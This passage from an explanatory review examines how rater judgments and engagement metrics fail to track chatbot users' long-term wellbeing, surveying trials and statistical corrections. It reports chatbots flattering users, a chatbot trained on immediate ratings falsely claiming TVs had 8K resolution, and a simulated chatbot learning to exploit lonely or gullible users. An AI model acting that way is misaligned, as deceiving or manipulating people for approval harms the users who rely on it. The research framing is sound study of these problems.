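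In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues looked for this separation in 2,028 British adults, who talked to a Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how strongly the model sought a relationship by adding a fixed pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal activity. This is harder for participants to override by talking to the model than written instructions are. The model's behaviour ranged from cold and formal to joking, confiding in people and claiming to have lived experiences.

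| Measure | Relationship-seeking versions compared with relationship-avoiding ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was, first conversation (0–100) | +11 |
| How engaging the AI was, twentieth conversation | +4 |
| How helpful it was, average over the month (0–100) | +0.2 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over (0–100) | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 |
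| Emotional health after four weeks (standard deviations) | 0.00 |
| Social health after four weeks (standard deviations) | +0.04 |

The warm versions lost most of their lead in appeal, yet people grew more attached to them, and wellbeing didn't change. The wellbeing estimates are fairly precise, with 95% confidence intervals from −0.05 to 0.05 for emotional health and from −0.02 to 0.10 for social health, so a month with a warmer chatbot probably has no large effect on the average person in either direction.

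A developer who chose a warm version based on ratings from the first conversation would have picked the version people still found more engaging a month later, after 20 conversations. But the developer would have expected nearly three times the lead it ended up with, and would have learned nothing about attachment from those ratings.

The evidence about wanting is weaker than the evidence about liking. The main measure of wanting was a single question about sadness, and reported sadness rose mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the AI. This may be the ordinary sadness people feel when a regular activity ends. Participants were also paid for each session, so the trial couldn't show whether they would have come back without payment. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, but people with warm versions did so no more often on average than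 people with cold ones.

Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. But about 68% wanted it more over time and 41% liked it less, so 28% would show both changes even if the two were unrelated. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern.

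It is unclear whether a chatbot's appeal fades over time. In this trial, people felt less understood as the weeks went by, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues' participants felt slightly more understood by the flattering and neutral AIs. The trials used different models and topics, and either difference could explain the contrast.

### Advice that people follow

Acting on a chatbot's advice is a much stronger sign of approval than clicking a thumbs-up. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, tested whether following the advice also benefits people. In their study, 2,302 people in the UK each had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice,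 as did 59.5% of the hobby group.

The researchers combined ten questionnaires into one wellbeing score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 points lower than the hobby group, relative to their starting scores. By the follow-up they scored 0.02 points lower, with an interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. About 6–8% of people in every group developed symptoms of depression or anxiety above a clinical threshold, so the averages don't seem to hide a subset of people whom the advice harmed.

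People who followed the advice felt better than people who ignored it, but people who followed advice about hobbies improved just as much. This may be because people who are ready to change something are more likely both to act and to feel better. A company that surveyed only its advice-seekers would probably count the improvement as a success, and without the hobby group, the researchers could easily have credited the chatbot too.

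The trial can't show that the advice was worthless, because the control group also talked to a chatbot. Both conversations may have helped, or neither. Twenty minutes of conversation is also very little. A friend's suggestion about a job application might not raise someone's wellbeing score after three weeks either, even if it led to a better job six months later.

Giving the model personal information raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, and people who got this tailored advice scored 0.05 points higher at follow-up than people who got general advice. But they did no better than people who had talked about hobbies.

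### Heavy users in the OpenAI and MIT studies

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab carried out a trial and a separate analysis of real ChatGPT use, and the two support different conclusions. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes both. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results of the trial.

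In the trial, 981 people were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. People with the engaging voice spent an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. In an A/B test, that difference would look like a 42% gain in engagement.

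At the end, people with either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who used text. For the engaging voice, the differences were 0.03 points on a four-point loneliness scale and 0.11 on a five-point dependence scale. These figures come from comparing people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. That partly undoes the random assignment, because the voice itself made people stay longer. Six minutes a day is typical with the engaging voice, but a text user who spends that long may be unusually keen on the chatbot.

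The best-known result is that people who used ChatGPT most ended up lonelier and more dependent, and socialized less. This is only a correlation, even though it came from a randomized trial, because participants chose how much extra time to spend. The correlation between time spent and the change in socializing was −0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. People who socialized less at the start also used the chatbot slightly more, so low socializing may be partly a cause of heavier use.

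In the usage analysis, a program checked more than three million real conversations for emotional signs, such as affection or requests for support, and 4,076 users answered a survey. The analysis focused on people who used ChatGPT's voice mode heavily. Most of them almost never showed these signs, but for a small minority, some signs appeared in more than half of their conversations. The analysis didn't track users' wellbeing, so it can't show how these conversations affected them. Its results suggest that a trial of about a thousand volunteers would include very few of the people most likely to be affected.

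*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 people who already used the companion chatbots on Character.AI, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with the characters predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because users had less contact with other people. This is by far the longest of these studies, but it lost almost two thirds of its participants and had no random assignment. Something else, such as the end of a marriage, could make someone both feel worse and talk more to an AI character.

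### How use can rise while benefit falls

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a mathematical model of how the amount people use a product can differ from how much they benefit from it. The company in their model wants to make its users happy, but it sees only how much they use the product. Its users sometimes act on impulse, so what they do can differ from what they want on reflection.

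A simplified example with invented figures shows the main idea. A woman opens an app at bedtime. Each of the first ten minutes is worth one point more to her than going to sleep. After that, each minute is worth half a point less than sleep, but impulse keeps her there for another $m$ minutes. Her total benefit is

$$B = 10 - 0.5\,m$$

| Change to the app | Minutes used | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| None ($m = 5$) | 15 | 7.5 |
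| Harder to put down ($m = 15$) | 25 | 2.5 |
| Harder still ($m = 22$) | 32, until she deletes it | −1 |
| Five more minutes worth having ($m = 5$) | 20 | 12.5 |

A company that tracks only minutes of use would see the first three rows as steady progress. Then the user would realize she was better off without the app and stop using it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's model also produces sudden quitting after a long rise in use. In the last row, however, the extra use comes from something she values. Growing engagement is therefore not a bad sign in itself, but a company can't tell from the minutes alone which change it has made.

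*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli et al., 2023) compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose for people with the tweets they would have seen in chronological order. The ranking favored angry posts and posts hostile to the other political side, and users did not prefer the political tweets it picked. When the researchers instead ranked tweets by what users said they wanted to see, there was less anger and hostility, but this ranking might have had the drawback of showing people more posts from their own side.

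Reading a feed is different from asking a chatbot for help, and a tweet that makes someone angry is easier to regret than a reply that agrees with them. Twitter's users could say they disliked what the ranking showed them, but Cheng and colleagues' participants rated the flattering AI higher when the researchers asked them directly. Surveys alone would not have solved the problem there.

### Trials that found a benefit

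Chatbots can improve wellbeing, at least when designed to. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week trial at several institutions of Flourish, a mental health AI app that participants had to use at least twice a week. People with the app reported more positive feelings than the control group by week four (d = 0.23), and the difference was larger by week six (d = 0.33). Loneliness fell in both groups but fell faster among people with the app, and their resilience rose. The analysis included everyone assigned to the app, however little they used it, so the result doesn't depend on the keenest users. However, people given a wellbeing app may expect to feel better, which could explain part of the gain.

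A chatbot's friendly manner doesn't seem to be enough to reduce loneliness. According to the University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting another student, chatting with a supportive AI, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the AI did no better than the journal. The researchers had based the chatbot, Sam, on principles from relationship science (*Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*). Fisher writes in *The human advantage we're not leveraging* that talking to Sam generally made students feel good at the time. A thumbs-up after each chat would have measured that feeling, but not whether students were less lonely after two weeks.

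The journal group was essential here, because first-year students may become less lonely or more lonely over a term whatever they do. Several of the other trials lacked a group that didn't use AI, and some lost many more participants than others:

| Trial | Length | Compared with | Share who finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | Neutral AI, challenging AI or no AI | 84% with AI, 90% without |
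| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Colder versions of the same model | 91% |
| Luettgau and colleagues | One conversation, follow-up after 2–3 weeks | A chat about hobbies | About 95% |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Other voices and topics | 39% of those recruited |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 days | The same AI without personal information | 90% |

The 39% is a serious weakness because people who found the chatbot useless or upsetting may have been the most likely to leave, in which case the results mainly describe those who had a good experience with it. In the trials with high completion rates, the comparison is the bigger limitation, because two chatbots that produce the same wellbeing may have helped equally.

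### The missing raters

None of the papers on these trials describes paid raters choosing between the responses that participants received, so the trials can't show directly whether raters' labels predict users' later wellbeing, or predict it better than users' own first reactions do.

Before their main trial, Kirk and colleagues had 297 outsiders read ready-made conversations with the steered model and rate how likeable and engaging it was. These conversations showed the same kind of behavior and so came fairly close to the ones that participants had during the four weeks, but the outsiders did not rate the participants' own conversations.

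Luettgau and colleagues used expert judgments to screen advice for harm. Clinicians, career coaches and relationship counselors graded sample advice, and the researchers trained a small AI model on their grades to check every response in the trial before the participant saw it. After reviewing the flagged responses by hand, the researchers considered only 0.09% of all responses potentially harmful. Most people followed the advice, yet they ended up no better off than people who had chatted about hobbies. The experts had graded the sample advice for harm, not for whether it would help.

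When raters judge the quality of advice, they seem to share some tastes with Cheng and colleagues' participants. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), raters scored GPT-4o's advice above the top Reddit comments and also judged it more sycophantic. The study didn't follow anyone who took the advice.

### The charge of paternalism

Adults are entitled to watch bad television, and it is hard to see why they shouldn't also enjoy a flattering chatbot. A wellbeing questionnaire reflects what psychologists consider important, and someone may reasonably care more about twenty pleasant minutes in the evening than about their score. On this view, it is paternalistic for a developer to withhold the replies people prefer because a trial found no lasting benefit.

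The trials give a developer little reason to overrule users for their own good. Most average effects on wellbeing were close to zero, and the clearest sign of harm from flattery was a small drop on an exploratory measure. Withdrawing a warm chatbot on this evidence would take away something people enjoy to prevent an average harm that researchers haven't clearly found. Severe harm to a few people would be a better reason to overrule users, but trials with one or two thousand volunteers can easily miss it.

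It is less clear that a first choice is what users want. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 500 people tried flattering, neutral and challenging AIs for three turns each, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was more useful. But when the researchers asked a different group what they would look for in advice, people valued emotional support and praise much less from an AI than from someone close to them. Both results reflect what people said they want. Making the flattering AI the default would also go against the choice of the 45% who preferred one of the other two.

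Users may also not realize they are choosing flattery. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study called the flattering AI objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one. A person who believes they are getting an impartial opinion hasn't agreed to be flattered, and telling them that the AI is flattering them is not paternalistic. Some might then choose differently, though others would no doubt still choose the flattering AI.

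The objection is also weaker when someone other than the user is harmed. A user who decides not to apologize after a flattering conversation may be content, but the friend who was owed the apology never chose to involve the chatbot. So far, the evidence for this harm is that people's stated willingness to make amends was half a point lower after talking to a flattering AI than after talking to one that told them they were wrong.

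## Methods for correcting rater judgments with evidence from users

Raters are quick and available in any number, but users know what they needed. A developer can therefore keep using raters and correct their judgments with a smaller amount of evidence from users. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, and each depends on an assumption that may not hold.

### Reweighting prompts and people

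The cheapest correction uses only counts. Survey researchers sort people into groups and give each answer a weight, a technique they call post-stratification:

$$w_s = \frac{P_s}{S_s}$$

where $P_s$ is the share of group $s$ in the population and $S_s$ is its share of the sample. The same formula works for prompts. In the first section's example, factual prompts made up 80% of the rater set but 40% of real use, so they get a weight of 0.5 and personal prompts get a weight of 3. Model A's win rate then falls from 56% to the correct 48%.

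Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, applied these weights to training labels. They simulated a population split evenly between people who are more likely to call tweets offensive and people who are less likely to, and a pool of raters with twice as many of the second group as the first. The weights were 1.5 for the first group and 0.75 for the second. Since only the ratio matters, they duplicated each label from the first group. A model trained on the adjusted labels estimated the share of people who would call a tweet offensive about as well as one trained on labels from a representative pool. But the adjustment hardly changed the model's accuracy on yes-or-no verdicts, and it didn't help with hate speech, which was rarer in the data.

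In the simulation, raters in each group always judged like the people they represented, but real raters may not. A retired person who does paid tasks online all day may have little in common with other retired people who use chatbots. If raters misjudge prompts within a category, giving that category more weight can make the result worse. The first section's example also included users who liked A's personal answers more than raters did. Those users preferred A 56% of the time overall. The raters' uncorrected figure happened to be the same, so reweighting would have replaced a correct answer with 48%.

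Small groups of raters also cause problems. *balance* (2023), which describes software for such adjustments, warns that people in these groups can get very large weights. In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 raters are over 65, but 20% of users are. Each of those 10 raters gets a weight of 20, and everyone else gets about 0.8. By a standard formula, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, the weighted average from all 1,000 raters is about as precise as an average from 215 equally weighted ones.

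Petrova and colleagues used a more cautious method in HUMAINE. Their statistical model estimated each AI model's overall quality and an adjustment for each age, ethnic and political group, shrinking the adjustments toward zero where there was little data. They then averaged the adjustments, weighting each group by its share of the population in the census. A developer would instead need each group's share of its own users, but few people tell a chatbot their age or how they vote.

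Reweighting also assumes that the mix of prompts stays the same whichever model people use. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example in which this assumption fails. Two models draft emails, and users count a draft as a success if they can use it. Both models succeed on 90% of routine emails, but the new model succeeds on 70% of difficult ones and the old model on only 30%. The new model's routine drafts are also much better written, so its users begin to trust it with difficult emails, while the old model's users mostly stick to routine ones. After this shift, the new model succeeds 72% of the time overall and the old one 83%. An A/B test that counted successes would then favor the old model, even though it is no better on routine emails and worse on difficult ones.

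Reweighting to a fixed mix would rank the models correctly in this case, but the size of the new model's lead depends on which mix the developer picks. The lead is 4 points on the mix of prompts that users send to the old model and 36 points on the mix they send to the new one. If the developer has only a single "writing" category, it won't notice that the mix has changed.

### Prediction-powered inference

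If raters misjudge prompts within a category, the developer needs some judgments from users. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes how to combine many easily obtained judgments with a few trusted ones and still get a valid margin of error. In AI research, the easily obtained judgments usually come from an AI judge and the trusted ones from people, but the same method works when the former come from raters and the latter from users.

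In this invented example, a developer wants to know how often users would prefer model B to model A. Raters favor B in 58% of 10,000 pairs of responses. For another 500 pairs, the developer collects judgments from both a rater and the user who asked the question. Raters favor B in 57% of these pairs and users favor it in 49%, so the raters overstate users' preference for B by 8 percentage points. Subtracting 8 points from 58% gives a corrected estimate of 50%.

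This estimate has no systematic error however bad the raters are, as long as the shared pairs are a random sample of the pairs the developer cares about. But it can be noisy. Suppose that the rater and the user disagree on 30% of the shared pairs. The difference between their verdicts on a pair is then −1, 0 or 1, with a variance of 0.30 − 0.08² = 0.294, and the standard error of the corrected estimate is

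$$\sqrt{\frac{0.294}{500} + \frac{0.58 \times 0.42}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.025$$

or 2.5 points. The 500 user verdicts alone would have a standard error of 2.2 points. The developer paid for more than 10,000 rater judgments and got a less precise answer than it would have had by throwing them away.

A tuned version avoids this by trusting the raters only partly. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a formula that, for this example, amounts to

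$$\text{estimate} = \bar{u}_{500} + \lambda\,(\bar{r}_{10{,}000} - \bar{r}_{500})$$

where $\bar{u}$ is the share of users who favor B, $\bar{r}$ is the share of raters who do, and $\lambda$ sets how much the raters count. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the simple correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the raters. The best value in the example is about 0.39, which gives an estimate of 49.4%. The most that tuning can cut the variance is roughly the square of the correlation between raters' and users' verdicts. The correlation here is 0.41, so the cut is about 16%.

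The table shows how the gain depends on agreement. In every row, raters overrate B by 8 points on average, and an estimate from the 500 user verdicts alone has a standard error of 2.2 points.

| Pairs on which raters and users disagree | Standard error, simple correction | Standard error, tuned | User verdicts that would do as well without raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 points | 1.4 points | 1,340 |
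| 20% | 2.0 points | 1.8 points | 770 |
| 30% | 2.5 points | 2.1 points | 590 |
| 40% | 2.8 points | 2.2 points | 520 |

At 30% disagreement, the 10,000 rater judgments are worth about as much as 90 more user verdicts. That much disagreement is realistic. Experts who rechecked Chatbot Arena battles disagreed with the voters on 17% to 27% of them, and people who judged answers to their own questions twice changed 32% of their choices. Having several raters judge each pair would help.

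The developer also has to estimate the best $\lambda$ from the same few user verdicts, and an error in that estimate can cancel the gain. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed that, for normally distributed data, the tuned version beats using the user verdicts alone only if the correlation between rater and user verdicts is at least $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of user verdicts. This threshold is only 0.045 with 500 verdicts, but 0.25 with 18. A developer that wants a separate correction for speakers of one language could easily have too few verdicts to meet it.

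*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for planning such a study, and a warning that treating cheap labels as trusted ones leads people to collect too few trusted labels. In the example, the developer would need about 2,400 user verdicts to get a margin of error of ±2 points without rater judgments, and about 2,070 with them.

Most of these methods assume that earlier answers don't affect which items people judge next, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), which develops a version that allows for such effects. Public rankings often violate this assumption by using earlier answers to choose the closest matchups, as HUMAINE did.

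Prediction-powered inference works well for deciding which of two finished models, A or B, users prefer. It is much less useful for training, because the developer learns that raters overrate B by 8 points but not which of the raters' 10,000 labels are wrong. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in the average, for example if raters are too generous to B on factual prompts and too harsh on personal ones.

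### Learning from each user's conversations

Correcting the average does nothing for users with unusual tastes. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, mostly at Meta, 2025) describes an attempt to train a model on individual users' preferences, using the WildChat logs. In a sample of 5,000 users, 50% preferred long, informative answers and 36% preferred short ones, so any single standard of length would disappoint a large group.

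They first had a language model write a profile of each user from past conversations, noting for example that the person likes statistics or step-by-step explanations. They then made preference pairs in two ways:

- When a user's next message asked for a change, a small Llama model rewrote its answer accordingly. The rewrite became the preferred response and the original the rejected one. About 27% of all user messages were of this kind, while only 1% were praise.
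- For other requests, the Llama model wrote 64 answers. A reward model that could see the user's profile scored them, and the best and worst became a pair.

The rewriting resembles WildFeedback's method, but the profile helps keep the model from learning to give everyone vegan recipes, as it might from the pasta example. When a training example includes a profile that mentions a vegan diet, the model can learn to give vegan recipes only to people with similar profiles.

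The test used OpenAI's o3 model to predict whether each of 100 users would prefer new answers to ChatGPT's original ones. The untrained Llama model won 32.5% of the time, and the model trained on rewrites won 52.0%. Training on rewrites made without the user's feedback produced a win rate of 46.3%, so the feedback itself accounts for less than six points of the gain. The model trained with feedback reached 54.9% when it was also given a profile as it answered.

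Without a filter to remove bad examples, the improvement shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5. The filter relied on reward models, which developers usually train on other people's preference labels. So this method, which Jin and colleagues present as an alternative to paid labeling, still seems to need general judgments of quality to decide which user complaints to learn from. Meta's work on hearts and on AI characters also combined evidence from users with general judgments of quality.

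Ten people also compared answers, and they preferred the two trained models to the original Llama model 73% and 74% of the time. But they were reading other people's conversations, and no WildChat user saw an answer written for their own profile.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses follow-up messages more directly. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains. The method compares the probability the model assigns to each word of its answer with and without the complaint in its input. Training then discourages the words that the complaint makes less likely, such as the unwanted rest of the sentence.

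### Verdicts after the outcome

All these methods treat a user's immediate reaction as the truth, so they would preserve any taste for flattery that raters and users share. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that someone who rates advice straight away is predicting how it will turn out, and that a chatbot can raise its rating by making the prediction too optimistic. One remedy is to ask for the rating after the outcome is known, which removes that incentive.

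Liang and colleagues simulated outcomes, because waiting for real ones would be slow and letting people act on bad advice would be unethical. They call the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In their main setting, a chatbot helps a customer choose between three products whose features only the chatbot can see. A larger language model plays the customer, who needs a particular feature. It talks to the chatbot, decides whether to buy, and finds out whether the product has the feature. It says which of two chatbots served it better only after learning the outcome. The simulator can work out the outcome without seeing the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating.

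For comparison, the researchers trained another chatbot on judgments made before the outcome. As training went on, simulated customers became more satisfied with it while their purchases got worse. In one conversation, it claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people on Prolific shop with one chatbot or the other:

| Average result | Trained on immediate verdicts | Trained on hindsight |
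|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit from the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The benefit score is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if they buy a product without the required feature. If they buy a suitable product, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid. A developer relying on immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot, even though it was far better for customers.

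These differences are large and the participants were real people, but they were shopping with imaginary money for a feature the researchers had assigned, and the outcome was a simple fact about a product. It is much harder to simulate what happens after someone sends their sister an angry letter. If the simulator wrongly predicts that the sister will apologize, hindsight feedback will reward the chatbot for writing angry letters. Liang and colleagues accept that complicated chains of events will need better simulations.

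They also checked the simulated customer against people, and it agreed with the majority of 30 participants in all ten scenarios they tried. With so few scenarios, a simulator that matched only three quarters of such majorities would still get all ten right about 6% of the time.

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected delayed ratings from people using chatbots for their own purposes. Eight people installed a browser extension for two weeks. It prompted them to rate conversations on subjects such as travel or homework, and to rate them again when they opened an email that seemed related. Of 182 conversations, 71 got a second rating, on average 44 hours after the first.

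When people changed their rating of how much they trusted an answer, they lowered it 32 times and raised it 8 times. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT described, then learned that the policy had been repealed. Neither a rater nor a user is likely to catch this kind of error at the time.

The statistics are weak, though. The change in trust was barely significant (p = 0.045), trust was one of five qualities the researchers tested, and all the ratings came from eight people. Being asked twice may also make people more critical. One participant said the repeated surveys had made them notice how often the chatbot agreed with them. A better study would ask some people again at random times, with no related event, to separate the effect of the outcome from the effect of being asked again.

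### Predicting long-term outcomes

Two days is still too short to show whether someone is better off, and few developers want to wait six months to choose between two versions. The economists Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang proposed a shortcut, the surrogate index, which predicts a long-term outcome from short-term signals. A developer first uses old records to learn how early signals $S$, such as active days in the first two weeks, relate to a later outcome $Y$, such as still using the product after six months:

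$$\mu(s) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S = s\,]$$

It then runs a short A/B test, calculates $\mu$ for each user, and compares the averages for the two versions.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the three assumptions behind this method. The A/B test must be sound. The relationship between the short-term signals and the long-term outcome must be the same in the old records as in the new test. Finally, the signals must capture everything about the new version that affects the long-term outcome, which is called the surrogacy assumption.

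Surrogacy fails if a response pleases people now and harms them later. Suppose (with invented figures) that each extra active day in the first two weeks raises the chance of still using a chatbot after six months by 3 points. An update that makes the chatbot more flattering adds 0.4 active days, so the index predicts a gain of 1.2 points. But people gradually realize that the praise is worthless, which lowers their chance of staying by 2 points however active they were at first, so the actual effect is a loss of 0.8 points. No amount of data from the first two weeks would reveal this loss, because nobody has become disillusioned yet.

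*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) calls this kind of reversal the surrogate paradox. It adds that old records can mislead even when surrogacy seems plausible. For instance, people with a lot of free time use a product more in the first week and stay longer, which makes an extra active day look more valuable than it is.

Surrogate indices have a good record on ordinary product changes. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from 14 days of Netflix data with the actual results by day 63. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time, though in many of those cases neither method probably detected a difference. Among the changes that were clear successes on day 63, the index identified 79% by one count and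 65% by another.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports that, after the first month, a surrogate index estimated the effect of a company's policy on 18-month revenue about as well as the real 18-month figures did. Choosing customers directly by their revenue over one to six months did not detectably beat what the company was already doing.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop of 26 experts, most of them from online platforms. The experts agreed that short-term and long-term effects rarely point in opposite directions, but they listed changes to content quality as one of the main exceptions. Facebook once turned off filters against clickbait and similar posts for a random group of users, who were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse,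 people at first searched more to finish the same task, then came back less often. YouTube lost watch time for three weeks after it demoted tabloid-style videos, but was ahead after three months.

Changing what a chatbot says changes the quality of its content, so chatbots may be more prone to reversals than Netflix was. Optimizing for the index makes reversals even more likely. One workshop participant gave the example of a team that knows activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, so it sends everyone a notification on day 7. The notification raises activity that day, but that activity no longer predicts activity on day 60.

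The long-term outcomes in all these cases are use and revenue, so even an index that predicted them perfectly would miss harm to people who keep coming back. A developer could in principle predict wellbeing instead, but would need old records that include it, and those might mislead too. If good moods after a chat usually go with a better social life, an index would have predicted that the flattering AI in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial would improve social satisfaction, which in fact dropped slightly.

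### Privacy, consent and cost

To reweight prompts, a company needs only counts of what people ask about, which it can collect without anyone reading a conversation. The other methods need more personal information. Eckman and colleagues note that even asking raters for demographic details raises privacy concerns.

Prediction-powered inference requires raters to read users' real conversations. This makes users' consent an ethical matter, and it can also bias the result if users who consent have different preferences from those who refuse. Suppose (with invented figures) that 60% of users agree to share their conversations and favor model B 49% of the time, while those who refuse would favor it 40% of the time. The true rate across all users is 45.4%, but the developer's estimate would settle near 49% however many verdicts it collected from the users who agreed.

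User profiles are the most sensitive kind of user evidence. WildChat's users had agreed to share their logs, but a company that profiles all its customers can't assume the same consent. Jin and colleagues leave privacy protection to future work. A profile could also contain signs of loneliness or gullibility, which the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' simulation learned to exploit. Users should at least be able to read and delete their profiles.

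Gebreegziabher and colleagues asked for consent in stages. Their extension kept browsing records on each participant's own computer, and at each follow-up participants chose whether to let the researchers see the relevant sites they had visited in between. This is a good model for small studies, though answering so many requests would become tiresome over months. The study was also expensive for the amount of data it collected. Participants earned $40 to $100 each, or roughly $4.50 to $11 per conversation rated twice. Liang and colleagues paid $1.10 for a five-minute session with a simulated outcome. HUMAINE's participants took about 15 minutes at £9 an hour, or £2.25 per comparison, so its nearly 24,000 comparisons would have cost roughly £54,000 in pay alone.

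At these prices, most developers could afford a few hundred verdicts from consenting users for each major release. They could also afford delayed ratings for subjects such as health, money and relationships, where it takes time to find out that an answer was bad. Long experiments cost more because engineers have to maintain an old version for months, and they also leave some users without a better one. But Sigerson and colleagues concluded that a company can't validate a surrogate index without running at least a few long experiments.
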